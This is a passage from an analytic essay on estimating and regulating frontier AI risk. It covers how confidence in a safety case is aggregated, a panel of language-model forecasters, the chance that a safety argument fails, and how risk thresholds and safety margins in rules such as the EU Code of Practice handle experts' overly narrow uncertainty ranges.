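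Barrett and colleagues also describe a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about the subclaims and subtracts the total from 100%. For ten subclaims at 95%, this gives 50%, while multiplication gives 60%. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only multiplication needs it, because the chance that at least one subclaim is false can never exceed the sum of each subclaim's chance of being false, however the subclaims are related. If all ten were always true or false together, the whole case would have a 95% chance of being true. An analyst who doesn't know how the subclaims are related can therefore say only that the chance lies between 50% and 95%.

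As in Carlsmith's chain of steps, every extra uncertain subclaim lowers the total, so a thorough safety case can look worse than a less detailed one. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the methods, advise using the totals mainly to compare arguments and to find weak points. Many safety engineers are more sceptical. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of numerical confidence and only one had a positive view. Using the totals for comparison is sensible, but as with ranking a model's inputs, a subclaim that someone has wrongly rated at 99% will not look like a weak point.

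### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues also adapted the Delphi method to estimate the probabilities. In this method, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The panel was 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini playing 40 kinds of expert, such as economists and policy analysts. It answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its answers fell below ten percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed less between rounds.

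The panel was tested on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd, even though the crowd had more recent information. It also gave less extreme probabilities.

This is encouraging, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of 100 events happen, someone who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated. The test also provides little evidence about calibration near 99%, where a safety case needs it, because checking such extreme probabilities takes many more questions, as described earlier.

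Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight objections to a cyber safety case was to hold up. For the objection that developers have little incentive to shut down their systems, the answer was 67% ± 6%. The 6% is the standard deviation of the answers across ten runs of the whole process, so it measures how repeatable the answer is, not whether the true probability is likely to be between 61% and 73%. If GPT-4o-mini is biased on the question, all 50 simulated experts share the bias in every run, and more runs would only give a more precise average of biased answers.

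The procedure also encourages agreement without checking whether the answers are correct. Simulated experts see one another's responses, the process ends when their estimates are close together, and experts whose estimates hardly change get more weight. For the Metaculus questions, Barrett and colleagues calculated a range around each probability by treating every estimate as if it were based on ten observations. Every estimate of 70% therefore gets the same range, however much information the language model has about the question. When Lorenz and Fritz compared language models' own ranges with known answers, as described earlier, the ranges often didn't contain the correct answer.

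Reproducible judgments are still useful. A regulator could rerun the panel to check that a company reported its answers accurately, although this wouldn't show whether the company had tried several prompts first. Researchers could also test whether answers the panel gives with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, using thousands of questions with known answers, far more than a human expert would be willing to answer.

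### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety case can have well-calibrated subclaims and still be wrong because the argument connecting them is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when scientists calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they give its probability *if their argument is sound*. The probability that matters for a decision also includes the cases where the argument fails:

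P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a company claims a risk of one in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument fails, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it does. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The table keeps the last two numbers fixed and changes only the claimed risk.

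| Claimed risk | Risk allowing for a failed argument | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,009 in a million | 1.01 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 in a million | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 11 in a million | 11 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 in a million | 10,000 |

The correction is negligible for moderate risks, but for very small ones the claimed figure hardly matters. A company that reduced it from one in a million to one in a billion would barely change the real risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who said in a talk that the chance of the Large Hadron Collider causing a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that such an estimate is mistaken is vastly greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

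Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into wrong theories, wrong models and wrong calculations, and find many examples of each. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because of a lithium-7 reaction that their model left out. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on calculating them correctly. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals.

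Physicists calculated that an earlier particle collider had less than a two in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in each would add up to a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It had relied partly on the Earth's survival as evidence, but nobody could have observed a world in which the Earth had not survived. They corrected for this and still found a very low risk.

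AI risk models rest on much weaker theory than particle physics, so they must be more likely to be wrong. Earlier sections described models that left out a second AI system, a common cause or a whole type of accident. In the invented example, the chance of damage above $1bn is 0.028% if the model is right. If there is a 10% chance that the model's structure is badly wrong, and a 5% chance of damage above $1bn in that case, the total chance is 0.53%. Widening the input ranges would not reveal this added risk, because the ranges describe uncertainty within the model.

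### Whether the extra numbers are just guesses

Nobody knows the chance that an argument fails, or the chance of disaster if it does, and the total risk depends heavily on both. In the one-in-a-million case, suppose the chance of failure could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the chance of disaster after a failure anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The total risk could then be anywhere from 1.1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

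But a company that leaves the two numbers out is also guessing. If it reports one in a million as the total risk, it assumes either that its argument can't fail or that failure would make no difference to the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that decision-makers must work with them.

The company can also work backwards from its risk limit. Suppose it will accept a total risk of 5 in a million, and its safety argument claims a risk of 1 in a million. The chance that the argument fails, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it fails, must then be less than about 4 in a million. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of disaster if it fails must be below about 0.4%, and the company has to explain why it believes that. Ord and colleagues did the same for the Large Hadron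 Collider and found no plausible numbers that met their illustrative limit without substantial further argument.

They also apply the objection to themselves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and people should take the claimed risk at face value. The risk in the example would then be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11, or 2 in a million, still double the claim. Their formula seems much more useful as a reason to distrust a tiny estimate than as a way to calculate a better one.

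A second argument can make a flaw in the first less harmful. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. The later safety report on the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments: tiny black holes would evaporate, any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and if both claims were wrong, cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Two AI risk models built from the same experts' ranges would not be independent.

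Outside reviewers can also find errors that the original team missed. Barrett and colleagues mention an external review that uncovered a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. They recommend that companies appoint people to find faults in a safety case, since those who wrote it have a motive to believe it.

### Applying a limit

Some industries set limits on risk itself. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

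Suppose a regulator allows at most a 0.1% chance that annual damage from the attacks in the invented example exceeds $1bn. The experts' stated ranges give a chance of 0.028%, so the system passes. If those ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, the chance is 1.5%, which is 15 times the limit, so the system fails.

Much smaller errors would change the result, even though the system seems to pass comfortably. The chance reaches the limit if every range should have been 1.12 times as wide on a log scale, which corresponds to a hit rate of 86%. An analyst would need nearly 400 seed questions to have a good chance of telling an expert with an 86% hit rate from one with the correct 90%.

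Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on risk give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Narrowing the range around an estimate is probably the least conspicuous way to do this, because nobody has to change their best guess. Because of this incentive and because AI risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk limits inform release decisions without determining them. Companies would mainly rely on capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a system can do certain things.

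*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that most AI companies already use capability thresholds. These are easier to test than risk thresholds, but someone still has to judge which capabilities would make the risk too high. If a company uses a risk model to set the threshold, overly narrow uncertainty ranges in the model could put it in the wrong place, and the test results alone would not reveal the error.

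Ziosi and colleagues also note that many companies consider only *marginal* risk, the increase over some baseline, and that their baselines differ. If each new system only has to be about as safe as the last one, total risk can rise a little at a time without anyone noticing. Estimates of marginal risk can also be distorted by mismatched ranges like those that helped make AI appear to reduce damage in two of SaferAI's models.

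### How current rules treat uncertainty

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to define risk tiers based on what a model can do, and allows them to include estimates of risk as well. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and explain the margin to the EU's AI Office.

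That phrase gives regulators a reason to ask about calibration. A company could answer with its experts' hit rates on seed questions, or with a comparison of its past forecasts with what happened. But the Code gives no minimum margin and no method for calculating one, and a company may express its estimates in words such as "moderate", for which a margin is hard to define. METR's (2025) template for companies that follow the Code says to base margins on the level of uncertainty.

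Companies also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Lohn works, considers it critical that they be required to set this standard in advance, so that they can't relax it just before a release. It would make sense to set the method for questioning experts and widening their ranges in advance too, since a company could otherwise adjust the estimate instead of the standard.

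Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds for all companies. Their central estimate is that giving the public access to the most advanced models through an ordinary programming interface would add about $68bn a year to expected cybercrime damage, compared with a reference level of $1bn. This is a single figure because they have not yet carried ranges through the calculation, but they show that the added damage stays above $1bn across the 90% range for total cybercrime. The 68-fold gap is large, though it would disappear if their estimates of the number of attacks, the success rate and the damage per attack were each about four times too high. For access restricted to vetted users, the result is much closer to the reference level and depends on their assumptions.

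Under their proposal, a model would need extra cyber safeguards if it can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. This trigger doesn't use the dollar figure. To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one success is enough to put the lower end above zero. Missed alarms are the more serious problem, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 11% chance of failing all ten attempts and avoiding the trigger. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%, a company would need 59 attempts without a success.

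For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues suggest applying extra safeguards if the 90th percentile of the estimated increase in an attacker's chance of success passes a set level, such as a doubling. They say the expert estimates this requires do not yet exist. When they do, ranges that are too narrow could delay the safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts put the median increase at 1.4 times and the 90th percentile at 1.9 times. The safeguards would not apply to the model. Widening the range to correct for a 70% hit rate would raise the 90th percentile to about 2.3 times, and they would apply.

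### Margins, percentiles and expected losses

A regulator could allow for uncertainty in several ways, and each would block some systems that are safe enough. The table compares five rules using variations on the invented example, in which the median annual damage changes but the ranges keep their original relative widths. A system is acceptable if its true chance of exceeding $1bn is below 1 in 1,000. Its median must therefore be below $16m if the experts are calibrated, or below $1.4m if their ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time.

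| Rule for approving a system | Highest median approved | Acceptable systems blocked if experts are calibrated | Unacceptable systems approved at a 70% hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance above $1bn is under 0.1% | $16m | None | $1.4m to $16m |
| The same, with a tenfold margin (0.01%) | $7m | $7m to $16m | $1.4m to $7m |
| Chance is under 0.1% after widening ranges by 1.59 | $1.4m | $1.4m to $16m | None |
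| 95th percentile of damage is under $100m | $11m | $11m to $16m | $1.4m to $11m |
| Expected damage is under $50m | $20m | None | $1.4m to $20m |

The tenfold margin misses many dangerous systems if the experts are overprecise. Catching them all at a 70% hit rate would require a margin of about 2,000 on the probability, or about 11 on the amount of damage. Margins that seem generous for ordinary quantities can therefore be far too small for tail probabilities.

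Analysts can partly check an upper-percentile rule, because seed questions can test 95th percentiles, though not 99.9th. However, the rule leaves out everything beyond the chosen percentile. Lowering the $100m limit would block more of the dangerous systems, but also more of the acceptable ones.

An expected-loss rule counts the worst outcomes and lets a company compare the harm with the cost of preventing it. But expected loss depends heavily on how bad the worst case can be, as the examples with widened ranges showed. In the table, the expected-loss rule blocks no acceptable systems only because its limit is loose. Under that limit, even if the experts are calibrated, it approves systems with medians between $16m and $20m, which are slightly too risky. With a limit of $25m, it would block some acceptable systems.

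Widening the experts' ranges and then applying the ordinary limit seems the best of these rules, because it corrects the error where it arises. But if the experts were already calibrated, this rule blocks more acceptable systems than the others do, so the analyst needs evidence about these particular experts to justify the widening factor.

Blocking a safe system means losing its benefits. A model that helps attackers find software flaws can also help defenders fix them, a benefit that Anterola and colleagues leave out of their estimates. But Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that exceeds a limit might have to notify its regulator or run further tests instead of cancelling the release. They also note that many industries use two limits and require companies to reduce any risk that falls between them as far as is reasonably practicable.

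Such a band would suit AI risk estimates well. A company could release a system that passes even with widened ranges, and would have to hold back one that fails even with the stated ranges. The system in the invented example passes with the stated ranges but fails with the widened ones, so the company would have to add safeguards or find better evidence before releasing it.
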